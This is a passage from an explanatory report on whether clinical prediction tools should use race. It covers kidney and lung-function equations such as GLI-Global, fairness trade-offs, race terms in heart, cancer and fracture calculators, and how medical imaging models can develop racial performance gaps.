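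For the 55-year-old man, the cystatin C test could determine whether he should be accruing transplant waiting time. With a creatinine of 3.5 and a cystatin C of 3.0 milligrams per liter, the combined equation gives an estimate of 18.6. With a cystatin C of 2.6, it gives 20.8. Using creatinine alone, the estimate is 19.8 in both cases.

This result weakens the strongest argument for the race term. Race improved the estimate because creatinine alone did not capture some information about the patient. A second blood test, for cystatin C, can supply much of that information without sorting patients by race. The remaining obstacle is practical, as Inker and colleagues wrote in 2021 that few doctors used cystatin C yet and that laboratories needed faster and cheaper ways to measure it.

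The professional federation for European laboratories kept the 2009 equation but removed its race term, partly because Black people make up a smaller share of the population there, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a 2024 review. This version avoids the new equation's error for non-Black patients, but it underestimated Black participants' kidney function the most in Inker and colleagues' test. The federation also recommends using cystatin C more often.

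## Lung function and the attempt at a race-neutral standard

Like the old kidney formulas, the lung equations that most professional societies recommended until 2023 made Black patients look healthier than White patients with the same test result. The lung equations are harder to check because they predict how much air a patient could breathe out with healthy lungs, which nobody can measure in someone who may already be ill.

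### How doctors interpret a breathing test

In spirometry, a patient takes a deep breath and blows as hard as possible into a machine. The machine records the total volume of air exhaled, called forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume exhaled in the first second, called FEV1. If FEV1 is low compared with FVC, something is probably obstructing the airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). If FVC is low but the ratio of FEV1 to FVC is normal, the lungs may be unable to expand fully.

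Tall people have bigger lungs, and lung volumes shrink with age, so a result of 3.5 liters can be normal for one person and low for another. Doctors therefore use a reference equation, which gives the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. They express the result as a percentage of that predicted value or as a z-score:

z = [(measured / predicted)^L − 1] / (L × S)

S measures how widely healthy people's results vary, and L corrects for a lopsided distribution. When L is 1, z is the number of standard deviations between the patient's result and the predicted one. The lower limit of normal is a z-score of −1.645, the 5th percentile of the healthy reference population, so 5% of those healthy people fall below it.

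*Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), the American Thoracic Society's official statement, gives the example of a 40-year-old man who is 6 feet tall and has an FEV1 of 3.50 liters. The table adds approximate z-scores.

| Equation | Predicted FEV1 | Lower limit of normal | Percent of predicted | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.84 L | 2.95 L | 91% | −0.6 |
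| White | 4.50 L | 3.56 L | 78% | −1.75 |

The same lung function result can be normal or abnormal depending on which equation is used. Aaron Baugh, a lung specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Harvard Public Health about a worker with severe symptoms whose results were normal with the machine set to Black. The worker mentioned that one of his parents was White, so his doctors changed the setting to White, and the same results showed significant disability.

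### From Cartwright to the 2012 equations

The physician John Hutchinson established the spirometer as a scientific instrument in England in the 1840s. He worked for a life insurance company and sorted his 2,130 subjects by occupation, social status and body type. Samuel Cartwright, a proslavery plantation doctor in the American South, sorted people by race instead and claimed that Black people's lungs had a 20% "deficiency". After the Civil War, Benjamin Gould's study of Union soldiers reported that Black soldiers had 4% to 12% less lung capacity. As Bhakta and colleagues point out, Gould did not mention that formerly enslaved soldiers had endured worse nutrition, more crowded camps and more tuberculosis.

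The modern correction dates from 1974, when Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill studied asbestos workers in Louisiana. They proposed raising a Black person's result by 13.2% before comparing it with the White standard, equivalent to lowering the standard by about 12%. They thought social and economic causes "may be unimportant" because so many studies had found a large racial difference. But *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) reports that their study also found no racial difference in the breathing capacity workers needed for a given level of exercise. That finding was a reason not to adjust for race when judging whether someone could work.

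Race adjustment could also protect Black workers. The 1978 federal standard for cotton dust lowered the predicted values for Black workers by 15% so that employers could interpret lung tests "without inadvertently fostering discrimination in hiring practices". If a mill rejected anyone below 80% of the predicted value, a Black applicant at 75% of the White standard would be turned away. With the adjustment, the same applicant would be at 88% and could be hired. The regulators acknowledged that other data suggested a racial difference of only 8%.

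The same adjustment hurt Black workers seeking compensation. In the 1990s, the manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers in Baltimore could not join a lawsuit over asbestos damage because they did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. A judge rejected the argument in 1999.

Many clinics did not adjust for race until fairly recently. In a 1990 survey of 181 laboratories in the United States and Canada, 53% made no ethnic correction. The American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society began recommending race-specific equations in 2005. In 2012, an international network called the Global Lung Function Initiative published GLI-2012, a set of separate equations for White, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. A fifth category, "Other", averaged the four.

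### How GLI-Global averages the groups

The network's 2022 replacement, GLI-Global, uses the same measurements from 74,187 people but gives one predicted value for each combination of age, sex and height. About 77% of those people were White and fewer than 5% were African American, so an equation fitted to the pooled data would have been close to the equation for White people. The developers therefore used inverse probability weighting, which gives people from smaller groups more weight so that each of the four groups counts equally overall. As a result, each Black participant counts about 16 times as much as each White participant.

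The American Thoracic Society recommended GLI-Global in 2023, and its European counterpart endorsed the decision. Bhakta and colleagues argued first that racial categories are a poor guide to biology and mean different things in different places. They also worried that race-specific equations treat the effects of pollution, poverty and discrimination as normal, which could delay a diagnosis. Finally, several studies had found that a single equation predicted symptoms and survival at least as well as race-specific ones.

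A majority of the society's workshop supported the decision, but some members worried about unmeasured harms, and the group had not consulted patients. Bhakta and colleagues also acknowledge that GLI-Global is a "race composite", because its developers used race to set the weights.

The weighting also has a technical flaw. Graham, Marcoux and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry*, point out that each group's weight is the same at every age, although the mix of participants changes with age. White participants, who had the largest predicted volumes, are especially numerous among young children and people over 65, so the average is skewed toward them at those ages. For women over 78 and men over 91 of average height, GLI-Global predicts a higher FVC than any of the four equations it replaced. The predicted volume also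 falls too slowly in later life, so a healthy person's z-score can fall as if they were developing a disease. Graham and colleagues prefer using the old "Other" category for everyone, which also does not require a patient's race.

### What the average assumes about the racial gap

Black Americans have lower average lung volumes than White Americans of the same age, sex and height. If harmful exposures cause the whole gap, a race-specific equation hides damage. If part of the gap has a harmless cause, such as differences in body proportions, an equation without race will label some healthy Black people as impaired.

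Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that every reference equation takes a position on this question, even if its developers did not intend to. They express the position as a share of the gap:

share = (GLI-Global − Black equation) / (White equation − Black equation)

Each term is the predicted value for the same Black patient. Using the Black equation amounts to assuming that harmful exposures explain none of the gap, and using the White equation amounts to assuming that they explain all of it. To find where GLI-Global falls, Adibi and Sadatsafavi used breathing test results from a national health survey that included 2,089 Black adults. They moved the predicted values gradually from the Black equation's toward the White equation's, and the resulting z-scores matched GLI-Global's most closely at 62% of the way.

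In an earlier study using the same survey, Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others estimated that social and environmental factors explain only 26.3% of the Black-White gap in FEV1. For Asian adults, the estimated share was 6.6%, but using the averaged equation amounts to assuming 39%.

If the average figures apply to the 40-year-old man, a 62% share gives him a predicted FEV1 of about 4.25 liters and puts him at 82% of predicted. A 26.3% share gives 4.01 liters and 87%. Under a rule with an 85% cutoff, the assumed share would determine whether he falls above or below it.

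A survey of adults can't fully capture the air they breathed as children or the infections they had, so the lower estimate may miss some of the damage and doesn't prove that GLI-Global overcorrects. Bhakta and colleagues cite a review in which socioeconomic factors explained from 2% to 43% of the gap in FEV1. But the 62% figure is no better supported, because it comes from giving four groups equal weight rather than from evidence about exposures.

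### A bad equation that predicts death well

Researchers can't observe what a sick person's lung function would be if they were healthy, so they have often tested reference equations by how well the resulting z-scores predict symptoms, hospital stays and death. Adibi and Sadatsafavi applied this test to a plainly wrong equation that predicts the same FEV1 for everyone, regardless of age, sex, height or race.

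They compared it with the two standards in people who had smoked or had a lung condition or symptoms. The table gives each equation's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same value for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Overnight hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
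| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

The wrong equation predicts death far better than either standard, probably because its z-score partly measures age. FEV1 declines as people get older, so an equation that ignores age gives healthy 80-year-olds low scores, and 80-year-olds are more likely to die soon. A doctor who used it would diagnose lung disease in many healthy people because they are old or short.

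Race can distort the test in the same way. Black Americans die younger on average, mostly for reasons other than lung disease, as Bhakta and colleagues acknowledge. An equation that gives Black people lower scores can therefore predict death better without measuring lung function any better. This weakens the survival evidence for GLI-Global, but it doesn't support going back to GLI-2012, which predicted most of the outcomes no better. Symptoms are a fairer test than death because they give the wrong equation little advantage, but the two standards predict symptoms almost equally well.

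### Why the score now depends on race

Doctors act directly on the output of the kidney equation, but in spirometry the equation supplies only the standard for comparison, and doctors act on the z-score. Removing race therefore has the opposite effect. GLI-2012 compared people with healthy members of their own group, so z-scores did not vary with race on average, which satisfies the fairness criterion called independence. GLI-Global does not meet this criterion because it compares everyone with the same standard, which gives Black people lower z-scores on average than White people.

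A doctor usually cares more about sufficiency, meaning that the same score carries the same risk in every group. In 2012, Peter Burney and Richard Hooper found that Black and White people with the same FVC in liters had the same risk of death. Race-specific scores therefore don't meet this standard, because a Black patient with a z-score of −1 has a lower FVC than a White patient of the same age, sex and height with that score. Adibi and Sadatsafavi conclude that an averaged equation suits medical care, but the evidence comes largely from survival studies and so has the weakness described above.

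An employer who wants to hire similar shares of each group needs independence instead, meaning that scores are distributed the same way in every group. When risk differs between groups, one score can't satisfy both criteria, so a change that helps in the clinic can lead to people losing or being denied jobs. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that this was predictable from the fairness theorems of 2016 and 2017, which the medical societies did not cite.

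### Who gains and who loses

Researchers estimated the effects of the switch by applying both equations to the national survey data and scaling the results to the U.S. population. The table gives the net change in the number of people in each category and in annual disability payments to veterans.

| Result of switching to GLI-Global | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volumes without obstruction | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
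| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Moderate to severe work impairment | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Veterans' disability payments | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

Most of these people have never taken the test, so the figures describe what would happen if everyone did. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports the same pattern in hospital records. The switch made the recorded impairment more severe for 22.8% of Black patients and less severe for 19.3% of White patients, and almost nobody in either group moved in the opposite direction.

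With the lower limit of normal as the cutoff, GLI-Global flagged more of the Black people who had symptoms or later fell ill, but also more of those who did not. Among White patients, it produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases.

A worse score can also keep a patient from having surgery. In an experiment, researchers gave 225 heart and chest surgeons a description of a lung cancer patient and randomly varied the equation used to calculate the breathing results. With the African American equation, 79.2% recommended removing the affected lobe of the lung, compared with 52.8% with the race-neutral equation, according to HealthDay's *Removing Race Correction From Lung Function Test Changes Clinical Management*. The operation can cure the cancer, so some Black patients could lose their best chance of survival. Others might avoid an operation their lungs could not tolerate. The surgeons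 were advising on an invented patient, so the experiment can't show which effect would be larger. Bhakta and colleagues note that guidelines recommend further tests before ruling out surgery for a patient with a low FEV1.

Patients whose scores improve can lose out too. Trials of cystic fibrosis drugs often admit only people whose FEV1 is 40–90% of predicted. *Spirometry thresholds for clinical trial eligibility* applied the new equation to 8,182 people in a British registry and found that more than 700 would become ineligible because their scores would exceed the 90% limit. The paper recommends widening the range to 30–95%.

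### Jobs and disability pay

The firefighting estimate covers all working-age adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, but the country has only about a million active firefighters. It also relies on an older National Fire Protection Association medical standard, which was replaced in 2025, according to Texas Tech University (2026). Baugh, Bhakta and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Understanding Firefighter Qualification Under Race-Neutral Spirometry & Evolving NFPA Guidelines*.

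Nobody knows whether Black applicants with lower spirometry results face more danger on the job. If they don't, the new equation would keep them out of jobs without making anyone safer. Bhakta and colleagues suggest giving people near a cutoff other tests, or hiring them with extra monitoring and protection. A treadmill test, which measures how much oxygen the body can use, reflects the physical demands of firefighting better than spirometry does. Early studies found that estimates of exercise capacity from FEV1 could differ from the measured value by as much as 150%.

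A lower lung function score can raise a veteran's disability pay. The national estimate implies that, under the race-neutral standard, about 216,000 Black veterans would receive more and 150,000 White veterans would lose either $1,991 or $4,110 a year. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned these estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

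Khazanchi and colleagues want agencies to encourage Black workers to seek new ratings, much as the transplant network gave back waiting time. For workers who would lose money, they suggest that agencies phase in the change by accepting the old equations for a limited time. They also argue that little evidence supports the cutoffs, whichever equation is used. In *Author Reply* (2026), Cooper and Stanojevic, who both helped develop GLI-Global, also call for a review of decisions based on thresholds.

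Official rules have changed more slowly than hospital practice. Mass General Brigham and the University of California, San Francisco have switched to GLI-Global, but as of July 2025 some programs run by the Department of Veterans Affairs and federal workplace safety agencies still required race-based equations. Most states rely on the American Medical Association's impairment guides, whose editors had approved the change in 2024 but not yet published it. The same measurement from a Black worker could therefore count as abnormal at a hospital and normal in a disability claim.

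## Should a clinical prediction use race?

The kidney and lung formulas help doctors judge how well an organ works. Many other clinical tools predict an event, such as a heart attack or a broken hip, and some give different answers depending on the patient's race. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as an input, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi.

By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from their tools for lung function, kidney function, heart risk and vaginal birth after a cesarean. Two societies had refused to remove it from tools for thoracic surgery and fracture risk because they thought the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients. Adibi and Sadatsafavi don't say how many of the 42 calculators have changed, but KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions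 that have moved away from race-based tools.

### The argument for including race

The argument for including race starts from a doctor's duty to choose the treatment with the best expected result for the individual patient. That choice depends on the patient's risk, and for some diseases, knowing a patient's race improves the estimate of risk. A tool that leaves race out will therefore misjudge the risk of some patients, who will get treatment they don't need or miss treatment they need.

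Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, turned this into a proof. In a simple version, the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, or would get it, counts as 1, and the cost of treating anyone counts as t. Treating a patient whose risk is r then has an expected net benefit of r − t, so the doctor should treat whenever r is above t. For patients who are alike on every input except race,

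E[max(r − t, 0)] ≥ max(E[r] − t, 0)

Here r is the risk for the patient's own racial group, and E is the average across groups. The left side is the net benefit when the doctor knows each patient's race, and the right side is the net benefit when the doctor doesn't. The left side can't be smaller, because a doctor who knows a patient's race can always ignore it.

Suppose the threshold for prescribing a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol) is a 7.5% risk of heart disease. Among patients with a certain set of test results, half are Black and have a 9% risk, and half are White and have a 5% risk. A tool that doesn't use race estimates a 7% risk for all of them, so nobody gets the drug. With one that does, the Black patients get the drug, for a net benefit of 1.5 per 100 of them (9 − 7.5), and the White patients still don't.

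The proof doesn't depend on why risk differs. Race can stand in for income, pollution or discrimination and still improve the estimate, even if the categories are crude. Manski and colleagues agree that society should try to prevent the disease earlier, for example through economic policy, but they point out that the doctor still has to treat patients as they are now.

The proof also depends on the doctor knowing the true risk in each group and on the data recording the outcome accurately. Manski and colleagues state both assumptions and explicitly exclude proxies like the cost label in the 2019 care-management software.

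### Race and missing family history

Poor medical records can give developers another reason to use race. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, who had never had colorectal cancer. Having a parent or sibling with this cancer is a warning sign. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported one, compared with 8.4% of White participants, and more Black participants didn't know whether they had one. Yet a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% versus 1.3%).

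After accounting for age, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among White participants but by only 0.98 among Black participants, which is practically no difference. A model without race has to use one multiplier for everyone, which in this case was 1.26. Zink and colleagues then added a race term and let the effect of family history differ by race. This raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model ranked Black participants by risk only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.611 instead of 0.608.

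The case for a race term here is good, but poor family records probably explain only a small part of the racial difference in cancer risk. Among participants who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer of White participants. Suppose one in ten of those Black participants really had an affected relative, and that this raised their risk by 80%, about the effect seen in White participants. The group's average risk would then rise by only 8%. Most of the difference must come from something else, and Zink and colleagues mention screening, access to care and the environment.

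### The argument for removing it

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) warned that race-adjusted tools may direct more attention or resources to White patients than to members of racial minorities. Whether a tool does this depends on whether its race term raises or lowers minority patients' scores. In the colorectal cancer model, the term raised Black participants' scores. But pediatric guidelines once treated Black race as a sign that a child was less likely to have a urinary tract infection. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) says this assumption was wrong and led to delayed or inadequate treatment for Black children. The American Academy of Pediatrics decided in 2020 to remove race from all its guidelines.

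Critics also object that race stands in for causes that doctors could measure directly, such as high blood pressure or poverty. Two Black patients may have very different blood pressures and incomes, but a race term adjusts their scores the same way.

Racial categories also fit many people badly. In 2021 a federal agency asked for comments on race in health algorithms, and *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the 42 replies. One professional organization wrote that doctors and patients don't know how to interpret results for people who are mixed-race, or neither Black nor White. Another reply noted that guidelines suggested using the White version of a heart-risk tool for groups that didn't have their own. Yet compared with White people, heart risk is generally lower among Latino and East Asian people and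 higher among Native American and South Asian people. This is an argument for better categories as much as for removing race, since a tool without race would also give all these groups the same estimate.

Errors in the outcome data are a more serious problem for the proof. *Accounting for bias in medical data* (Smith, 2024) describes University of Michigan research that found Black patients are less likely than White patients to get tests for severe illnesses such as sepsis. Some sick Black patients therefore count as healthy in the data used to train models.

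Suppose White and Black patients are two equally large groups, and a disease affects 10% of each. Doctors have diagnosed it in 9% of the White patients but 6% of the Black patients. The threshold for treatment is a 7% risk.

| | White patients | Black patients | Who gets treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a model with race | 9% | 6% | White patients only |
| Score from a model without race | 7.5% | 7.5% | Everyone |
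| True risk | 10% | 10% | Everyone should |

The model with race predicts the records better but leads to worse treatment. The data violate one of the proof's assumptions, so this result doesn't contradict the proof. Zink and colleagues also acknowledge that a race term may not help if the label is biased.

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a 2026 study of emergency patients, found that adding race to a model could lead it to underestimate some groups' chance of admission. The study suggests using race to audit such models instead. Admission records reflect doctors' decisions, and some patients who needed a bed may not have been given one.

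The last objection concerns how a race term affects people's thinking. David Jones, the Harvard historian who coauthored the 2020 paper, said that using race in medicine "provides a precedent for people to think that race is real", according to The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*. A doctor who sees "Black" listed as a risk factor next to smoking may assume the difference is natural and not ask what causes it. This harm is hard to measure, and so hard to weigh against missed treatments. But if a race term does little for patients, even a small harm could outweigh the benefit.

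### How often race changes a decision

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), Coots, Saghafian and colleagues estimated how much race terms help patients. They took recommended tools for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, all of which used race, and made a version of each without it. They did this by calculating each person's score as if the person belonged to each racial group in turn, then averaging the scores, with more weight on groups that were more common among people with similar characteristics.

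The versions without race underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. White people's scores changed little because they are the majority, so the average is close to theirs. The errors were large but rarely changed what a doctor would recommend. In the table, net benefit is per 10,000 people, and a benefit of 1 means treating or screening one person who has the disease or would get it.

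| Decision | Risk threshold | Same recommendation with or without race | Net benefit without race | Gain from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Manski and colleagues had shown that the gain from adding race equals the share of patients whose treatment changes, multiplied by the average gain for those patients. Both numbers are small here, because only people near the treatment threshold get a different recommendation, and at the threshold the benefits and drawbacks of treatment cancel out. If adding race moves someone's estimated risk of heart disease from 7% to 8%, the statin's net benefit is only 0.5 per 100 such people.

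Small average gains can still be large in total. A gain of 2 per 10,000 among 50 million adults would be worth as much as treating 10,000 people with the disease at no cost. Some racial groups gained more than others, but none gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases. The same researchers also found modest gains for diabetes in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*.

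Using race matters much more when there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. Coots and colleagues imagined a shortage in which only people with a risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, could get statins. Using race would then benefit Black people by about 80 per 10,000. A tool without race might put someone with a 13% risk at 11%. That person would miss a treatment with a net benefit of 5.5 per 100 such people, far more than someone near the usual threshold would lose.

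Using race in a prediction can do the most good and the most harm when a treatment is scarce, which is also when people object to it most. *Predictably unequal* distinguishes decisions where everyone wants to be at the same end of the scale, such as who gets a donor organ, from decisions where patients want an accurate estimate, such as whether to take a statin. Moving a patient down a waiting list because of race raises ethical problems that don't arise when patients are deciding about their own treatment.

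Coots and colleagues assumed that the tools that use race gave the true risks, so their results can't show whether those tools are accurate. They also assumed that the right treatment helps every group equally, which may not hold for breast cancer. Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than White women, but their death rate from it is 40% higher. A race term that accurately predicts who will get the disease lowers Black women's scores, although they may benefit more from preventing it.

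### Predicting whether colorectal cancer will return

After surgery for colorectal cancer, patients need tests to check whether the cancer has come back. A model that predicts recurrence could help doctors decide who needs the most testing. Khor, Haupt and colleagues built such models from the records of 4,230 patients at Kaiser Permanente Southern California (*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, 2023). Within three years, the cancer had returned in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other racial and ethnic groups.

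The model without race was well calibrated for patients overall, but it underestimated the risk of high-risk Black patients and overestimated that of low-risk ones. Adding race mostly fixed this. The next table shows the results of flagging everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. It gives net benefit as a percentage of what a perfect model would achieve.

| Group | Missed recurrences, without race | Missed recurrences, with race | Net benefit, without race | Net benefit, with race | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
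|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

Khor and colleagues concluded that including race made the model fairer on several measures, but their estimates of net benefit are less favorable. Based on each group's recurrence rate, the model with race missed roughly ten more recurrences among White patients than the model without it, and roughly ten fewer among everyone else. For Black patients, it caught only about one more recurrence and wrongly flagged 74.9% of those without a recurrence, up from 65.0%, so net benefit fell slightly. For Hispanic patients, flagging everyone would have been better than using either model.

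These differences are small, and chance could explain many of them. The study had 554 Black patients, of whom about 76 had a recurrence. The proof assumes that doctors know each group's true risk, but developers have to estimate it, and in a small group the estimate can be poor. Khor and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each racial group, and these models ranked patients less accurately in every group than the model without race did.

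Small studies can't show that race is irrelevant, either. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, the researchers' procedure for choosing useful inputs did not select race. They estimated that Black patients had 1.08 times the odds of advanced growths in the colon that White patients had, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.54, so a substantial difference in either direction is possible.

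### Heart and birth tools that dropped race

The American Heart Association left race out of PREVENT, its 2023 heart-risk equations. Coots and colleagues' results suggest that omitting race does little harm when patients and doctors use the score to decide about statins. But they tested an older tool with race averaged out, whereas PREVENT's developers fitted new equations, so the results are only a rough guide to PREVENT.

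Developers can replace some of the information that race carried with a score for the poverty of a patient's neighborhood. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite PREVENT as an example. Such a score is closer to a cause of illness than race is, but it is crude because rich and poor patients on the same street get the same value.

The birth calculator is the clearest example of replacing race with a medical condition. It estimates the chance that an attempted vaginal birth will succeed after an earlier cesarean. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues report that, under the old version, Black and Hispanic women had half the odds of getting a recommendation to try. According to Jain and colleagues, an academic group told the federal agency that most of the women it interviewed learned only during the interview that the calculator used their race.

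In 2021 the developers replaced race with a history of chronic high blood pressure. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues write that this condition is more common among Black and Hispanic women and explained their higher risk. They call the new calculator more accurate for all patients but don't give its accuracy for each group, which is needed to judge that claim.

The calculator's label is also open to question, because whether a woman gives birth vaginally depends partly on when her doctor decides to operate. If doctors turned to surgery sooner for Black women, the old race term would have reflected the doctors' behavior, even though the calculator's prediction was about the patient.

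### Surgery and fracture tools that kept race

Surgeons use risk models to advise patients, and health systems compare surgeons' results with the models' predictions. In its reply to the federal agency, one professional organization argued that removing race could make surgeons less willing to treat minority patients. For example, if Black patients had a 3% risk of dying and White patients a 2% risk, a model without race might predict 2.2% for both. A surgeon with mostly Black patients would appear worse than an equally good surgeon with mostly White patients.

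This argument works if the extra risk comes from something the surgeon can't control. But suppose 3% of a hospital's Black patients die because they get worse care there, and the same is true at other hospitals. A model that includes race would predict a 3% death rate for Black patients, so the hospital's results would look normal. To decide which model is fairer, researchers need to know why the patients died.

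An organization also told the agency that using race had not reduced minority patients' access to heart surgery over the previous decade, and that the gap in outcomes between Black and White patients had narrowed. That is reassuring, but it can't show what would have happened if the models had left out race.

In July 2025, Medicare stopped collecting some race and ethnicity data, which removes race from its calculations of expected deaths at dialysis centers. This could make thousands of centers' ratings look better or worse without any change in their care, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026).

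The fracture tool, FRAX, has separate U.S. versions for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian patients. A Black patient gets a lower score than a White patient whose other risk factors are the same. Vyas and colleagues objected that this could lead doctors to undertreat Black patients for osteoporosis. In a 2020 reply that Manski and colleagues summarize, Kanis and coauthors wrote that treatment differs by race even among patients with the same fracture risk. They argued that researchers can find these differences in treatment only if they predict risk accurately.

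Kanis and coauthors have a point about research, but doctors also use the score to decide whom to treat. If the lower scores are wrong, the tool hides part of the treatment gap, because some Black patients who need treatment won't appear to qualify. Bone specialists are also divided. Adibi and Sadatsafavi list a task force report from the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research among those that recommended revising or removing the use of race.

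### What patients think

Most people in two recent surveys accepted the use of race. Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries in January 2026, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. About 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as an input to clinical calculators, and 88% were comfortable if their provider explained the reason. Only 13% agreed that clinical decisions should never use race. Fewer than half (47%) were comfortable with postal codes, which is a problem for developers who want to replace race with a neighborhood score.

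The other survey, by Diao and colleagues, covered a nationally representative sample of 1,750 U.S. adults. About 80% preferred that their doctor use all available information, including race, and 20% preferred that the doctor leave race out.

Lung specialists may support race-specific lung equations less than the people in the international survey did. In that survey, 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% preferred the averaged ones. In a separate survey of 66 U.S. lung specialists, 9% recommended race-specific equations and 64% recommended averaged ones.

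These results show that developers can't assume patients want race removed, but they don't show that people have accepted any particular tool. *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* notes that its international respondents were volunteers from an online panel. The American question also made inclusion sound attractive, because few people would ask a doctor to ignore useful information. Many people who accept the use of race in principle may still dislike the categories. Depending on the algorithm, 22% to 43% of the international respondents did not see themselves represented in the options.

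### What would decide a particular case

Both sides would rather measure the causes of illness than use race. Manski and Mullahy told The EDU Ledger that medicine will need race only until researchers can better measure things linked to it, such as exposure to pollution. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues also want tools to include social and environmental conditions. Critics of race terms agree that deleting race is not enough. *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026), which Jones coauthored, warns that biased historical data can still distort a model after its developers remove race. Some image models can infer race even when it is not in their input data.

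The main disagreement is over what to do until better measurements exist. The best choice depends on the tool, and researchers can test much of this. They should first check whether the records miss more disease in one group than in another. If so, a race term may reproduce that error.

If the records are sound, researchers can look for the causes that race stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) describes a method in which researchers collect data on a reference population, choose variables related to the outcome and identify those that explain the difference between groups. They then build models without race and compare them with the race-adjusted version on similar data and on data from a different population. If the models without race do as well on both, there is little reason to keep the race adjustment.

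If race still improves the predictions, researchers need to find out whether it also improves care. They need to count how many decisions would change, and in which direction, and estimate how much the affected patients would gain or lose. A race term that changes only a few decisions, all of them close calls, may not be worth the objections to it. If the term determines who gets a scarce treatment, a hospital needs much stronger evidence to either keep it or remove it.

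For the fracture tool, researchers would have to follow Black and White patients closely enough to find fractures that no doctor had recorded. If Black patients break fewer bones than White patients with the same other risk factors, removing race would lead some of them to take drugs they don't need. If they break as many, their lower scores are keeping some of them from treatment that could prevent a fracture.

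## Scans and sensors that perform differently by race

Developers train X-ray models to predict diagnoses rather than medical costs, and they usually don't include the patient's race as an input. The models can still miss more disease in Black patients than in White patients, because the images, the labels and the X-ray machines may all differ between groups.

### How a gap arises without race or cost

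Developers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible overall, so errors in a small group have little influence on the result. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, is about 68% White, 19% Black and 3% Asian. If a disease looks slightly different in a small group, or if that group tends to have different diseases, the model has few examples of those differences to learn from.

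The labels may also be less accurate for some groups. Collections like MIMIC-CXR are too large for experts to grade every image again, so their creators used software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. If the radiologists overlooked more disease in one group, a model trained on these labels learns to treat that group's abnormal scans as normal.

Equipment can also affect accuracy. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a 2022 review, reports that models for chest, eye, brain and skin images have all lost accuracy on data from a new source. If Black patients more often go to hospitals that supplied none of the training images, this loss will affect them more.

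A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but not in general. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. Doctors at the cancer clinic often put a ruler next to a growth to track its size. If 90% of the malignant images and 10% of the benign ones show a ruler, a model that only looks for rulers will classify about 90% of new images from the same two clinics correctly. On phone photos without rulers, it will call every cancer benign. This becomes a racial gap if patients of one race are less likely to reach the cancer clinic.

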